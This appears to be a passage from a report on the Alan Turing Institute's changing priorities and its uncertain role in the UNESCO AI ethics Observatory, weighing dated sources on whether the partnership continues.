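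By October 2026 the institute was describing itself differently. In an advert for a senior scientist to work on "sovereign" language models, the Alan Turing Institute's *Vacancy Search Results* lists its main areas as environment, sustainability, defence and national security, and fundamental research in AI. The list omits ethics, but it may be incomplete, since it also omits health, which had been one of the three priorities.

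The Alan Turing Institute's public policy pages were still online in May 2026. One of them listed about 20 examples of the programme's impact, including the Council of Europe assessment, the AI Standards Hub and two older projects connected with the UN, but not the Observatory. The omission probably has little to do with the move towards defence, because the newest example dates from February 2025, before Kyle's letter. Another example is from 8 February 2024, three days after the Observatory's launch, so the Observatory could have been added when it was news. Whoever chose the examples may have thought that a method adopted by an international body was better evidence of impact than a share in a website.

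### Who runs the Observatory now

UNESCO almost certainly maintains the Observatory's site. ITU lists the Observatory as an ongoing project with no end date and gives Irakli Khodeli at UNESCO as the contact. Applications to the civil society network also went through UNESCO staff. No public agreement commits the Turing to maintaining the site, and the institute is not known to have worked on it after the launch.

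Werner's article of 14 November 2024 is the last source with an exact date that names the Turing as a partner. ITU's *United Nations Activities on Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025), the catalogue of UN projects for 2024, also names it and came out slightly later. The catalogue is weaker evidence of a working partnership, because perhaps nobody checked whether each institution on the standard list was still involved. Neither UNESCO nor the Turing has announced an end to the partnership, but no known source from 2026 names the Turing as a partner.
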